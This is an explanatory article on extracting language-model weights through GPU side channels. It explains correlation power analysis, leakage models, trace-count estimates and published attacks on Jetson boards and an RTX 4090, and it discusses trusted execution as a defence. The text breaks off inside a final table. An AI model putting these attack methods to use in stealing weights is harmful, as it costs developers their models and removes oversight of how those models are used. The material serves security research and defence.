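# GPU side-channel attacks on language-model weights, and secure GPU execution as a defence

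## What are model weights, and how can a GPU leak them?

A large language model is a program that continues text. Nearly everything it has learned is stored in a very long list of numbers called its weights, which companies that sell access to such models usually keep secret. To run a model, they have to load its weights onto graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do thousands of multiplications at once. A working GPU draws power, warms up, emits radio waves and takes longer on some jobs than others. A side-channel attack uses effects like these to work out something about the secret data inside the chip.

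Researchers first used side-channel attacks in the 1990s against the encryption on smartcards, and much later used them against neural networks. They have since identified the design of networks running on GPUs and recovered the weights of small image-recognition networks. A language model's weights are harder to recover because there are far more of them.

### Weights and architecture

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which transforms the numbers it receives. The architecture specifies the number, type, size and order of these layers. The weights, or parameters, are the numbers inside the layers, which training adjusts until the output is good. In a language model, most weights are in large tables called matrices. Three of these, called W_q, W_k and W_v, multiply the numbers that represent the text, letting the model relate one word to another. Training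 sets the values in W_q, whose dimensions are part of the architecture. Two developers can therefore train quite different models from the same architecture, but anyone who has both a model's architecture and its weights can run that model.

In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), RAND, an American research institute, called the weights the "crown jewels" of an AI developer's work because they are the product of its spending on data, algorithms and computing. A thief avoids these costs, for which only rough estimates exist. *Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) gives a figure of up to tens of millions of dollars for a network. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2025) gives over $100 million for models such as GPT-3 and GPT-4, which fits GPT-4 better than the smaller GPT-3.

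The weights are also an unusually compact target for theft. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) contrasts them with a developer's know-how, which is scattered across source code, documents and people's heads. In VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, Anthropic's security chief, Jason Clinton, said he spent perhaps half his time "protecting that one file".

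Weight theft creates safety and privacy risks as well as financial ones. A company that runs a closed model on its own servers can watch for misuse and ban accounts. Someone who runs the model on private hardware escapes that oversight and can remove the model's refusals. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* explains this for models whose developers publish the weights, and the same applies to stolen models. Models can also retain pieces of their training data, so a theft may expose medical records or other private material.

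A weight stored at 16 bits takes two bytes, so a model with 1 billion parameters takes 2 GB and one with 70 billion takes 140 GB. The H100, a data-centre GPU that NVIDIA (2022) introduced, has 80 GB of memory, so the larger model needs at least two. Developers can shrink the file by storing each weight less precisely (at 4 bits, 70 billion parameters take 35 GB), at some risk to quality. Either size is far larger than a common encryption key, which has 128 bits, compared with more than a trillion bits in 140 GB.

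### The path of the weights through the hardware

To serve a model, the server first reads the weights file from disk into the memory of its central processor (CPU). According to NVIDIA's *Programming Model*, the company's guide for programmers, every application starts on the CPU, called the host, and the host's code copies data to the GPU and launches programs there. Until they are copied, the weights are ordinary data in CPU memory. The side-channel signals at this stage are those of any CPU program, chiefly how long it runs and which parts of the CPU's cache it uses. A cache is a small, fast store for recently used data, and programs on the same chip often share one.

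The weights travel from CPU memory to the GPU over PCIe, the standard link between a processor and its add-in cards. On an H100, this link moves at most 64 GB per second in each direction, so half of a 140 GB model takes a little over a second to arrive. If another device shares part of the route, its own transfers slow down during that time, and an attacker can measure this delay. Tan and colleagues built timing attacks on this congestion in *Invisible Probe* (2021). *CloakLM* (2026), which proposes disguising how weights are laid out in GPU memory, cites that paper among several studies of shared GPU links.

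The weights then normally stay in GPU memory for as long as the model is in service. For each token (a word or fragment of a word), the model turns the token into a list of numbers, and the GPU fetches each layer's matrices from memory and multiplies. An H100 reads about 3 TB per second, so reading 70 GB of weights once takes about 23 milliseconds. The chip's main cache holds 50 MB, less than a thousandth of the weights. If a model uses all its weights for every token, the GPU therefore has to fetch nearly all of them again at each step, which gives an eavesdropper a new chance to measure each time.

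Memory chips emit electromagnetic radiation as they work. On a consumer GPU, Horvath and colleagues found in *Kraken* that the emission was much stronger at the memory's frequency than at the frequency of the GPU's core clock, which paces the arithmetic. They used the weaker core-clock signal because they wanted traces of the values, whereas the memory signal mostly shows that the memory is busy, which is useful for telling operations apart. The main cache can also leak information because the whole GPU shares it. A second program can detect that its own data has been pushed out of the cache because the data takes longer to fetch.

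The arithmetic happens in streaming multiprocessors (SMs), the GPU's many near-identical processing blocks, of which an H100 in its larger version has 132. An SM runs threads, small strands of one program, in groups of 32 called warps. It keeps the numbers in use in registers, its smallest and fastest storage, and feeds them to its Tensor Cores, units that do nothing but multiply small matrices and add up the results. In one case that *Kraken* analyses, a single instruction multiplies a block of 16 × 16 inputs by a block of 16 × 8 weights, with all 32 threads of a warp supplying the numbers and receiving the answers. Each answer is a sum of products,

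s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ,

where the w are weights and the x are inputs. A long sum takes several instructions, so the chip stores a partial sum in a register and then overwrites it with the next one.

That overwriting is where an individual weight is most exposed. Changing a bit from 0 to 1 or back uses a little energy, which shows up in the power draw and the radiation. The number of bits that flip is the better predictor of this signal when a register is overwritten, and going from 0111 to 0100 flips two. When a value travels over a shared bus, the better predictor is the number of ones it contains, which for 0100 is one. *BarraCUDA* (Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2023) tested both rules on small GPUs made for devices such as cameras and drones. Because any one weight has a tiny effect and thousands of other threads are switching at the same moment, attackers average over many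 recordings, or traces, and test guesses against them using a statistical method called correlation power analysis.

All this switching also affects the GPU's total power draw and temperature. These measurements are coarse, but *Energon* (2025) used them to sort eight language models into architectural families. A model too big for one GPU can also leak information through the traffic between GPUs. They exchange intermediate results over NVLink, NVIDIA's direct GPU-to-GPU link, which carries up to 900 GB per second on the H100. Those results are not weights, but the timing and volume of the traffic depend on how the layers are built.

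### What counts as a side channel

The security glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes a *side channel* as a way for an attacker to infer a secret by observing things like execution time, memory use, power consumption or electromagnetic emissions while a program runs. The program works as intended, and the attacker doesn't have to break into it.

A covert channel uses the same physical effects to send information deliberately. NIST's definition requires "two cooperating entities" that pass information in violation of the system's rules. For example, one program might occupy a shared cache to send a 1 and leave it alone to send a 0, while a second program, which is not allowed to receive data from the first, times its own reads to detect the difference. Papers on GPU security often demonstrate a covert channel first, which proves that a shared component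 can carry information across a boundary. But the channel's speed is weak evidence of how fast anyone could extract weights, because the sender in the experiment is built to transmit a clear signal and a model server is not.

An attacker can also take a model in two other ways, neither of which involves side channels. One is to read the weights directly from memory. *GPUBreach* (2026) describes an attack in which a program on the same GPU gains access to memory that does not belong to it and copies out a language model's weights. The attacker doesn't have to infer the weights, but the attack depends on a fixable flaw.

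The other is to question the model through its public interface and train a new one on the answers, which is called distillation. US security agencies accused six China-based firms of doing this on a large scale to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Because the developer controls the interface, it can limit the number of questions or make the answers less precise, but neither measure prevents leaks through radiation from the chip.

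### Three attackers

How much of this an attacker can use depends mostly on where he stands.

Someone with physical access can measure the hardware itself. In *BarraCUDA*, the attacker opens the device and puts a probe next to the chip to measure radiation and power draw in fine detail, which is realistic for a smart camera or drone that anyone can buy. The attacker also has to know the inputs, and in some cases choose them, because the signal depends on both weight and input. The attacker in *Kraken* has a harder task, using an antenna at a distance without opening the machine. NVIDIA acknowledged the *BarraCUDA* findings and recommended that users follow its guidelines for preventing physical access. That is a reasonable answer for a guarded data centre, but it does not help a company that ships its model inside a product.

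A co-tenant is another customer of the same cloud provider whose programs run on the same server or even the same GPU. This attacker can only use software. He can time his own programs to detect when someone else is using the shared caches and links. If customers take turns on one GPU, he can also measure delays as it switches between programs. *Leaky DNN*, an attack that Mohammadi and colleagues cite, recovered layer dimensions from these delays. GPUs also report their power and temperature to software, and if the provider leaves those readings open, the co-tenant gets a coarse version of what a probe would measure. But he must first get his programs onto the same machine as the model, which he can't do if the developer reserves whole servers for itself.

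The operator of the machine is the strongest of the three. This may be a cloud company, one of its employees, or an intruder who has taken over the host system. The CPU starts every copy and every GPU program, so whoever controls it can log their order, size and timing, which reveal much of the model's architecture. On an ordinary server, the operator hardly needs these logs because he can read the weights from disk or CPU memory. He can usually probe the hardware physically too.

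The main defence against the operator is the trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-protected area that the machine's operating system and owner are not supposed to be able to read or alter. The customer checks the TEE remotely through attestation. The hardware sends a signed report that proves its identity and lists the software it has loaded, and the customer releases the weights only if both are as expected. TEEs began on CPUs, and NVIDIA extended the idea to GPUs with the H100, which it calls a confidential GPU.

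### What an attacker can come away with

The architecture is the least valuable target. Stealing it gains an attacker nothing if the model is open, because the developer has published it, but a closed model's architecture reveals design decisions that may have taken many experiments to reach. Attackers often recover an architecture by narrowing down a list of candidates. Mohammadi and colleagues report that *Cache Telepathy*, an attack on shared CPUs, cut the possible architectures for the image-recognition network VGG-16 from 5.4 × 10¹² to 16.

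A working substitute for the model is worth more to an attacker than knowledge of its architecture. To make one, the attacker trains another model, typically by distillation, until it behaves much like the original. A side channel helps only a little with this. It can reveal the architecture, which helps the attacker choose what to train, but they still have to collect the original's answers and pay for the training. The copy may also answer differently from the original on questions the attacker never asked.

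An attacker who has the exact weights has the model itself and needs no training. But an error in an early layer distorts everything the later layers compute. Mohammadi and colleagues note that even minor noise in the recovered values can badly damage accuracy, so recovering 90% of the weights does not mean recovering 90% of the model's accuracy.

Many companies adapt an open model with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original matrices unchanged and trains a small correction to them. An attacker can download the original weights and has only the correction left to extract, so Horvath and colleagues base their language-model scenario in *Kraken* on this case. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, which has about 16.8 million weights, a typical correction consists of two thin matrices with 65,536 entries in total, or 0.4% as many. Attackers do not have this advantage against models that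 were trained from scratch and kept closed, which are the models whose theft RAND worries about most.

An attacker usually needs to know a model's architecture before recovering its weights, because a side channel never shows a weight directly. The attacker guesses a weight's value, predicts what the chip would have emitted, and compares the prediction with the measurement. This requires knowing which weight is multiplied by which input, when, and in what number format, all of which follow from the architecture and the software that runs it. In *BarraCUDA*, the attacker first builds a network of the same architecture on an identical device, with weights they chose, to learn where and when the weights leak, and then attacks the victim's network.

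An attacker who can read GPU memory directly can copy a model's weights before knowing which model it is. The attack in *GPUBreach* does this, then identifies the model's family from simple statistics, such as the average of the weights in each layer and the share of zeros.

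## How do electromagnetic measurements reveal individual weights?

Attackers recover individual weights with correlation power analysis (CPA), a guess-and-compare method that Brier, Clavier and Olivier published in 2004. It works on electromagnetic radiation as well as power draw, and finds one weight, or at most a few, at a time.

### Testing a guess

Suppose an attacker knows every number x that a device multiplies by a secret weight w. He records the device's electromagnetic radiation as it computes, changing x each time, until he has a large set of traces. Then, on his own computer, he picks a candidate value for w and calculates, for each x, what the device would have written into its register if the candidate were right. This value is the next partial sum, which is w·x plus whatever the register held before. He predicts how strong a signal each write would have produced and checks whether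 his predictions rise and fall with the measurements. He repeats this for all the candidates and keeps the one whose predictions match best.

A leakage model is a rule that turns a number into a predicted signal. In *BarraCUDA*, Horvath and colleagues tested the Hamming weight, HW(a), which is the number of ones in a value's binary form, and the Hamming distance, HD(a, b), which is the number of bits that flip between two values. If a register starts at zero, the first write flips as many bits as the new number has ones, so the two models agree. *Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis* (Brosch, Probst and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses the Hamming weight for the first product and the Hamming distance for every later sum.

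To compare predictions h with measurements t, the attacker computes Pearson's correlation coefficient:

r = Σ(hᵢ − h̄)(tᵢ − t̄) / √( Σ(hᵢ − h̄)² · Σ(tᵢ − t̄)² ),

where h̄ and t̄ are the averages. The result is 1 if the two series move together perfectly and close to 0 if they have nothing to do with each other. Adding a constant to the measurements or multiplying them by a positive one changes nothing, which is convenient, because the attacker doesn't know how many microvolts a flipped bit is worth.

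Suppose all values are whole numbers, the secret weight is 3, the register starts at zero, and the attacker feeds in 1, 3, 5, 7 and 11. The attacker multiplies each of four candidate weights by each input and predicts the Hamming weight of the product. For candidate 3 and input 5, the product is 15, or 1111 in binary, so the predicted Hamming weight is 4.

| | x = 1 | x = 3 | x = 5 | x = 7 | x = 11 | Correlation |
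|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured signal | 5.2 | 4.7 | 7.1 | 6.3 | 4.9 | |
| Candidate 3 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0.98 |
| Candidate 5 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 5 | −0.42 |
| Candidate 6 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0.98 |
| Candidate 7 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | −0.40 |

The attacker can rule out 5 and 7 but can't tell 3 from 6, even with more traces. Doubling a binary number only adds a zero at the end, so 3x and 6x have the same number of ones whatever x is. The same is true of any w and 2w.

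A partial sum already in the register breaks the tie. Suppose an earlier multiplication, by a weight the attacker has found, left a 5 there (0101 in binary). If the secret weight is 3, the five inputs change the register from 5 to 8, 14, 20, 26 or 38, which flips 3, 3, 2, 5 and 3 bits. If the weight is 6, the new values are 11, 23, 35, 47 and 71, and the flips are 3, 2, 3, 3 and 2. Carries in the addition make the two patterns differ, so the measurements can fit only one of them.

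The first weight in a sum has no such help, and switching to floating-point numbers, the format of most large models, doesn't remove the problem. A 16-bit floating-point number has a sign bit, five bits for its exponent (the power of two that sets its scale) and ten for its significant digits. Doubling it normally changes only the exponent. In *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026) simulated this for a trained image classifier and looked at the rival value most easily confused with the true weight. In the first layer, the two Hamming weights differed by exactly one in 78% of cases and not at all in 21%. A nearly constant difference hardly affects a correlation, so the two values remain hard to tell apart. In *Kraken*, Horvath and colleagues suggest guessing the first two weights together, which for 8-bit weights raises the number of candidates from 256 to 65,536.

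After choosing a value for one weight, the attacker uses it to compute the partial sum needed for the next, and continues this way through the layer. The recovered layer then lets the attacker calculate the inputs to the following layer. In published experiments, researchers know the true weight, so they can report its key rank, which is the number of wrong candidates that score higher. A rank of 0 means the attack succeeded. A real attacker sees only the scores, and must use the gap between the best candidate and the rest to judge whether to believe the result.

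### Why a weak signal takes so many traces

Five measurements were enough above because the example had little noise. On a GPU, the flips in one register are a minute part of the signal, and ρ, the correlation for the true weight, can be a few thousandths. Wrong candidates don't score exactly zero either. With N traces, the correlation between two unrelated series scatters around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√N. The true weight stands out only if ρ is several times larger than that, say z times:

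ρ > z/√N, and so N > z²/ρ².

The right z depends on the number of wrong candidates, because the more there are, the more likely one is to show a strong correlation by chance. The strongest chance correlation is typically about 3 standard deviations from zero among 256 wrong candidates and about 4 among 35,000, so z = 5 leaves some margin. Halving the correlation quadruples the number of traces needed. At z = 5, a correlation of 0.1 requires 2,500 traces, 0.01 requires 250,000 and 0.001 requires 25 million.

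The number of traces needed grows as 1/ρ², but using this rule to estimate the actual number tends to give too low a count. Candidates very close to the true weight give almost the same predictions and score almost as well, so telling them apart takes more traces. This multiplies the total by some factor but doesn't change how it grows with ρ.

The rule also shows why parallel hardware is harder to attack. If n registers switch at the same moment, independently and equally strongly, and the attacker predicts only one of them, ρ can't exceed 1/√n. The number of traces needed then grows in proportion to n. Brosch and colleagues simulated a chip whose only noise came from its own parallel multipliers, and the signal-to-noise ratio was close to zero once more than 16 of them ran together. CPA often succeeds at very low ratios, but it needs more traces to do so.

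### From microcontrollers to GPUs

The first attacks of this kind on neural networks avoided the problem by targeting simple chips. In *CSI-NN* (2019), Batina and colleagues measured the electromagnetic radiation of microcontrollers, the small processors in household devices, running at 20 and 84 MHz. According to Brosch and colleagues, the attackers used CPA to recover the weights, combined it with the visible shape of the traces to find the layers, and identified each activation function (the simple non-linear step after a layer's sums) by how long it took.

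An attack on such a chip can need only a few hundred traces from the target. Fillo, Mikulec and colleagues (2026), in *Guess My Weight*, recovered one weight of a four-layer toy network, correct in all 32 bits, from the power draw of a microcontroller running at about 7 MHz. Their attack succeeded 99% of the time with 171 traces and every time with 263 or more. They first recorded 50,000 traces with known weights to learn what each signal level looked like, a method called a template attack. They made these recordings on the same board they later attacked, whereas a thief would have to use another board of the same type.

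Researchers recovered network architectures from GPU measurements well before they recovered weights. Maia, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?*, held a $3 magnetic sensor a few millimetres from a GPU's power cable. A GPU finishes one step of a network before it begins the next, and the current drops sharply in the short pause between them, which divides the trace into visible segments. The researchers trained a classifier on their own GPU to identify the operation in each segment, trained further models to estimate its size, and then adjusted the estimates until every layer's output fitted the next layer's input. They reconstructed large image networks, including the 101-layer ResNet101. Because their signal depended on the kind of operation and not noticeably on the values being computed, it could reveal an architecture from a single query but was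 no use for CPA.

### The first weights from a GPU

Horvath and colleagues presented *BarraCUDA* at USENIX Security in August 2025 and claimed the first recovery of network weights from a GPU through a physical side channel. They attacked two of NVIDIA's Jetson boards, which are small computers for robots and cameras. The older Jetson Nano has one streaming multiprocessor and the newer Jetson Orin Nano has eight, while an H100 has 132.

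The attacker must open the device and know the network's architecture and inputs. On the Jetson Nano, where the network used 16-bit floating-point weights, the attacker doesn't have to choose the inputs. Each partial sum there depends on one new weight. Horvath and colleagues considered only values between −5 and 5, which leaves about 35,000 candidates for each weight.

The Orin Nano ran the network with 8-bit integers (INT8), which created a different problem for the attacker. One instruction multiplies four weights by four inputs and adds all the products at once, so the register shows only their combined effect. Guessing four 8-bit weights together means considering 2³², or about 4.3 billion, combinations. If the attacker can set three of the four inputs to zero, only one weight affects the sum, which leaves 256 candidates. This is easy in the first layer, because the attacker supplies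 its input, but in deeper layers the inputs come from the network itself. Horvath and colleagues proposed waiting for runs in which the right inputs happen to be zero, or calculating images that make them zero, but did not show that either works.

To find the instant at which each weight leaks, the researchers ran a standard leakage test on a practice device. They recorded one set of traces with the target weight fixed and another in which it changed at random, keeping everything else the same. Welch's t-test then compares the two sets at each instant:

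t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(v₁/n₁ + v₂/n₂),

where m, v and n are the mean, the variance and the number of traces in each set. By convention, a t above 4.5 or below −4.5 counts as a sign of leakage. For the first weight on the Jetson Nano, 30,000 traces produced a clear peak. Recovering weights on the same board took up to 20 million. The gap matters for reading this literature, because a peak shows only that the signal depends on the weight, and the dependence may be too faint or too tangled for anyone to work back to the value.

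Collecting the traces took ten days on the Jetson Nano and one day on the Orin Nano. GPU threads don't run at exactly the same moment every time, so the researchers spent another day or two aligning the traces. Each weight then took six minutes of computation in the 16-bit case and five in the 8-bit case. At six minutes each, a million weights would take one machine more than eleven years, or a thousand machines about four days. This is roughly what Horvath and colleagues meant when they called full extraction beyond their own means but not those of a state or a large company.

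Adding parallel work made the attack only somewhat harder. When the Orin Nano processed 16 images at once, the number of threads in the first layer rose from 512 to 7,232, but the number of traces needed per weight rose only from about 300,000 to 500,000. A small GPU can't run that many threads simultaneously, so most of them wait and the layer takes longer. A data-centre GPU can run far more of them at once.

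The target was a version of EfficientNet-B0, an image classifier with millions of weights. The researchers report recovering 9,564 parameters from its first two layers on the Jetson Nano and 316 from its first layer on the Orin Nano.

### Turning a GPU's parallelism to advantage

*BarraCUDA* attacked the GPU's general-purpose arithmetic units. Large models mostly run on Tensor Cores, which produce many more results at once. If the attacker still predicts only one register, all the others add noise. *Kraken*, which appeared in March 2026, builds on the observation that the other registers are also partly predictable.

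In the instruction that Horvath and colleagues studied, a warp multiplies the same weight by 16 different inputs at the same time and writes 16 different sums. The attacker knows all the inputs. So for each candidate weight he can predict the bit flips in all 16 registers and add them up:

P = HD(s₁, s₁′) + HD(s₂, s₂′) + … + HD(s₁₆, s₁₆′),

where sᵢ is the old content of a register and sᵢ′ the new. He correlates this total with the traces. In the idealised picture used above, predicting 16 registers in place of one cuts the number of traces by a factor of 16.

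The second improvement relies on a network applying the same weight more than once. An image network slides a small group of weights, called a kernel, across the whole picture, so one trace contains several moments that depend on the same weight. The researchers added up the predictions for two or three of these moments. They also added the matching samples from the trace and squared the total, because this worked best in their tests. Cryptographers have long combined samples like this to defeat masking, a countermeasure that splits a secret into random parts. The researchers did it to reduce the number of recordings they needed.

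The target was again an Orin Nano, this time running a two-layer network with 8-bit weights. Horvath and colleagues recovered all 288 weights of the first layer. Each result in this layer mixes four weights, so they had to choose inputs with zeros to isolate one. For the simpler attack, which predicts one moment per weight, they give two different averages in consecutive sentences, 300,000 traces and then 100,000, without explaining the difference. In a single example, combining three moments brought one weight to rank 0 after about 10,000 traces, but they report no average for the combined attack.

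| | *BarraCUDA*, Jetson Nano | *BarraCUDA*, Orin Nano | *Kraken*, Orin Nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic units | General-purpose | General-purpose | Tensor Cores |
| Weights | 16-bit floating point | 8-bit integer | 8-bit integer |
| Inputs | Known | Chosen | Chosen |
| Traces per weight | Up to 20 million | 300,000 on average, 3 million at most | 300,000 or 100,000 on average; 10,000 in one combined attack |
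| Layers reached | Two | One | One |

Horvath and colleagues contrast their result with the "millions of traces" that *BarraCUDA* needed. That figure is accurate for *BarraCUDA*'s 16-bit attack on the older board. But on the board and weight type used in *Kraken*, *BarraCUDA* averaged 300,000 traces, and *Kraken*'s simpler attack needed between a third as many and the same number. *Kraken* also targeted Tensor Cores at a clock speed about 50% higher, both of which should have made the attack harder. Its 10,000-trace result is a clearer improvement in trace count, if it holds for other weights.

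### Random weights and trained ones

The network in *BarraCUDA* had random weights. Testing with random values is normal in cryptography, where keys are random, but someone stealing a network would want a trained one. According to Qaiss and colleagues, three of whom worked on both attacks, both papers also assumed that the earlier weights in a sum were known when testing a later one. A real attacker would have only their own guesses for those earlier weights, and some would be wrong.

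Qaiss and colleagues therefore simulated the attack on trained networks without correcting the attacker's mistakes. They began with noiseless measurements, which give the attacker the exact bit count. Under these conditions, CPA finds a complete key for AES, the standard encryption method, in fewer than ten traces. But for a trained eight-layer image classifier with about 550,000 weights, 150,000 traces were not enough to recover every weight exactly.

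Much of the difficulty comes from rounding. A 16-bit floating-point number has a fixed number of significant digits, so the gaps between representable values widen as the values grow. Between 8 and 16 the gap is about 0.008, so adding 0.003 to 8 gives 8. As a partial sum grows, rounding more often removes the small difference between a weight and the next possible value, and both candidates then give the same register content. This happened with about half of all inputs for the second weight in a sum, and with nearly all inputs late in a long sum.

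The same rounding makes many of these errors harmless, because if two weights lead to the same sums, the network behaves the same with either. With 5,000 noise-free traces and without any training, the simulated attack produced a copy of the eight-layer classifier that matched the original's accuracy of about 84%, although many of the copy's weights were slightly off. So the warning from Mohammadi and colleagues that small errors can ruin a stolen model doesn't hold for every kind of error.

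Depth is a harder obstacle. In the simulations, the number of traces needed rose steeply for later layers, although Horvath and colleagues had expected it to stay the same. For VGG-11, an image network with 11 layers, about 500 noise-free traces were enough to recover an approximate second layer, 1,000 for the third, 2,000 for the fourth and 5,000 for the fifth. The full network took 20,000. For the 21 layers of ResNet-18, 200,000 traces were not enough, and the computing had already cost more than $5,000. Qaiss and colleagues attribute the rise to the way classifiers discard detail at every layer until only the category is left. The values in deep layers therefore vary less from one picture to the next, and CPA needs variation to tell candidates apart. Real photographs worked considerably better as inputs than random pixels. The researchers infer exponential growth from three image networks,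 though, and a language model performs a different task and may not lose variety in the same way.

An attacker who recovers only the early layers can keep them and train the rest. In these experiments, that needed much less data than training the whole model from scratch.

All of this assumed perfect measurements. To find a realistic noise level, Qaiss and colleagues simulated the *BarraCUDA* attack with random weights, treating earlier weights as known, and raised the noise until the success rate resembled the original's. The resulting noise had a standard deviation of 850, in units of one flipped bit. The number of flips in a 16-bit register has a standard deviation of only about 2, so ρ is roughly 2/850, or 0.002, and the rule of thumb with z = 5 gives between 4 and 5 million traces, before accounting for near neighbours. With 12.24 million traces, the simulated attacker recovered 86%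 of the first layer's weights exactly and 76% of the second's. When the researchers used a trained EfficientNet-B0 with realistic pictures and let errors in earlier weights carry over, the same number of traces yielded 33.9% of the first layer's weights and 1.7% of the second's.

These figures are for floating-point weights, and the noise level is an estimate from one older board. *Kraken*'s techniques would improve the figures, but nobody has measured by how much on a trained network. Qaiss and colleagues did not test integer weights, which they think may be easier to recover.

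Nobody has yet extracted a complete trained network, even a small one, from a GPU using electromagnetic measurements. *BarraCUDA* and the close-range part of *Kraken* both targeted the first layer or two of image networks on boards meant for cameras and robots. *Kraken*'s separate test on a language model used a consumer graphics card and was only a proof of concept. For data-centre GPUs, Horvath and colleagues suggest locating every multiprocessor and recording them in parallel with several probes, but they have not tried this. Qaiss and colleagues note that GPT-3 has 96 layers and doubt that better probes and more traces will be enough without a new method of attack.

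## Has anyone extracted a language model's weights from a GPU's emissions?

No published attack has recovered all the weights of a language model, or even of one layer, from a GPU's emissions. The closest result is in *Kraken*, where Horvath and colleagues ranked candidate values for three weights of a small model and put the true value first for one of them.

### Three weights from a metre away

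Horvath and colleagues targeted Llama 3.2 1B, an open model from Meta with 1.24 billion weights, running on an RTX 4090, a powerful consumer graphics card. They left the cooler on because removing it to reach the chip may overheat the card. They recorded the card's radiation with an antenna, first 25 cm from the chip and then 1 m away behind glass.

The attack used the GPU's clock signal like the carrier wave of an AM radio station. The signal radiates at a steady frequency, and the chip's activity slightly changes its strength. A receiver tuned to that frequency can discard the carrier and keep only these changes, which takes much cheaper equipment than recording the full signal.

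The same t-test that *BarraCUDA* used showed that the radiation depended on a single weight in W_q and, in a separate test, on a single weight in W_k. Each test took 300,000 traces. For W_k, the GPU processed 128 copies of the same input at once, which probably made the signal clearer than it would be on a real server, which processes different requests together.

To recover weights, the researchers used 4,000 different inputs and averaged 500 traces for each, or 2 million in total. They assumed that the attacker already knew the first seven weights in a sum and had to find only the eighth. Because the weights in Llama's first layer are all smaller than 1 in magnitude, they tested 5,106 candidates rather than all 65,536 possible 16-bit values. (That count fits magnitudes from a millionth to 1. The paper prints a lower limit of 10⁻¹⁰, which would give about 8,500 candidates.)

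From 1 m away, the true weight ranked first among the candidates in W_q (key rank 0), fifth in W_k (rank 4) and twelfth in W_v (rank 11). If the traces contained no information, the average rank would be about 2,550, and a rank of 11 or better would occur about once in 425 attempts. The traces therefore seem to leak information about the weights, but an attacker who took the top candidate each time would have got two of the three weights wrong.

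An attacker could keep a shortlist of candidates for each weight, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Twelve candidates for each of eight weights make 430 million combinations for one sum, and a real attacker wouldn't know that twelve were enough. Horvath and colleagues present the three weights as examples and give no success rate over a larger number, so it is hard to say how typical they are. They describe exploiting the leakage at this distance as "not yet practical".

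Other details of a model are easier to recover from a GPU's radiation than its weights. In the same recordings, each generated token appeared as a separate burst of activity, so an eavesdropper could count the tokens. ModelSpy, an attack described in Nanowerk's *Single antenna can steal AI model blueprints through walls* (2026), identifies a network's architecture, meaning its layers and their settings, from up to six metres away. *Kraken* assumes the attacker already knows the architecture.

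An attacker can also recover the text a model produces. In *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs*, Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues (2026) ran a version of the same Llama model on the CPU of a Raspberry Pi, a small hobby computer, and held a probe next to the processor. After training on labelled recordings, their attack was 97.2% accurate at identifying which of 50 sensitive words the model had produced. A second version estimated the 2,048 numbers the model uses to choose its next token, then used the model's published weights to turn them into words. For words it had not been trained on, the correct token was among its top 100 candidates, out of 128,256 possible tokens, in 67% of cases.

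Here the attacker knows the weights and wants the data, which is the reverse of weight theft. This is a much smaller problem, because a rough estimate of 2,048 numbers can be enough to guess a word, whereas stealing the model means finding more than a billion.

### Why language models are harder to attack

On the RTX 4090, one Tensor Core instruction multiplies eight weights by eight inputs and puts only the total in a register. Guessing eight 16-bit weights together means searching 2¹²⁸ combinations. Limiting each weight to 5,106 values still leaves about 2⁹⁹ combinations, far too many for any computer to search.

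With an image network, the attacker can avoid this by choosing an image that sets the unwanted inputs to zero. The microcontroller attack by Fillo and colleagues was easier still, because they chose the number that the target weight was multiplied by. A language model looks up each token of its input text in an embedding table, which holds a fixed row of numbers for every token (2,048 numbers in Llama 3.2 1B). The attacker can choose the row but not the numbers in it, and can't count on finding rows with zeros in the right places.

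Horvath and colleagues propose a way to do without the zeros. They split the sum into the part that depends on the target weight and everything else:

s = w₈x₈ + s₂, where s₂ = w₁x₁ + … + w₇x₇.

If s₂ stays the same in every trace, the attacker can guess it as a single 32-bit number along with w₈, without knowing the seven weights behind it. The 5,106 candidates for w₈ add about 12 bits, so the search is at most 44 bits per weight, or about 22 trillion combinations. Horvath and colleagues argue that this is feasible for an attacker with enough computing power who needs only a small subset of the weights.

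That seems optimistic. *BarraCUDA* took about six minutes to test about 35,000 candidates for a 16-bit weight. At that rate, testing 22 trillion candidates would take one machine about 7,000 years. Averaging the traces first, as in the far-field experiment, leaves much less data to process and might make the search a few thousand times faster, but one weight would still take a year or more. A more efficient search might be faster, though nobody has demonstrated one for this problem.

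The more basic difficulty is keeping s₂ constant. The attacker needs to change x₈ while keeping the other seven inputs the same, but choosing a different token changes all eight. Horvath and colleagues acknowledge this and mention that laser faults, which disturb a chip with a focused beam, could force part of the sum to a constant value, but they doubt that this would be very practical. Otherwise, they say, the attacker would have to target the individual multiplications inside the Tensor Cores, and they did not establish exactly how those units compute their intermediate sums. An attacker on a language model therefore can't normally set up the search that the 44-bit bound applies to.

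A large GPU runs many computations in parallel, which adds noise to the attacker's measurements. This affects an antenna more than a close probe, because the antenna picks up emissions from the whole chip, while the probe can be placed over one part of a single multiprocessor. A busy server also processes several customers' prompts together, so an attacker who sends their own prompts knows only some of the inputs, and the other customers' prompts add noise.

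Long prompts may help the attacker, because the same weights multiply every token. Each weight therefore leaks many times, and *Kraken*'s method of combining leaks should apply. Rounding should also be less of an obstacle than in the simulations by Qaiss and colleagues, which kept running sums at 16 bits, where rounding often erases the effect of a small change in a weight. Llama on the RTX 4090 adds up its products at 32 bits, so neighbouring candidate values for a weight should more often give different results.

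### How long a whole model would take

If someone solved these problems and could attack a language model's weights as quickly as *BarraCUDA* attacked those of an image network, attacking the 1.24 billion weights of Llama 3.2 1B would take about 11,800 machine-years. This estimate uses the faster of *BarraCUDA*'s two rates, five minutes of computing per weight.

| What the attacker extracts | Weights | One machine | 1,000 machines |
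|---|---|---|---|
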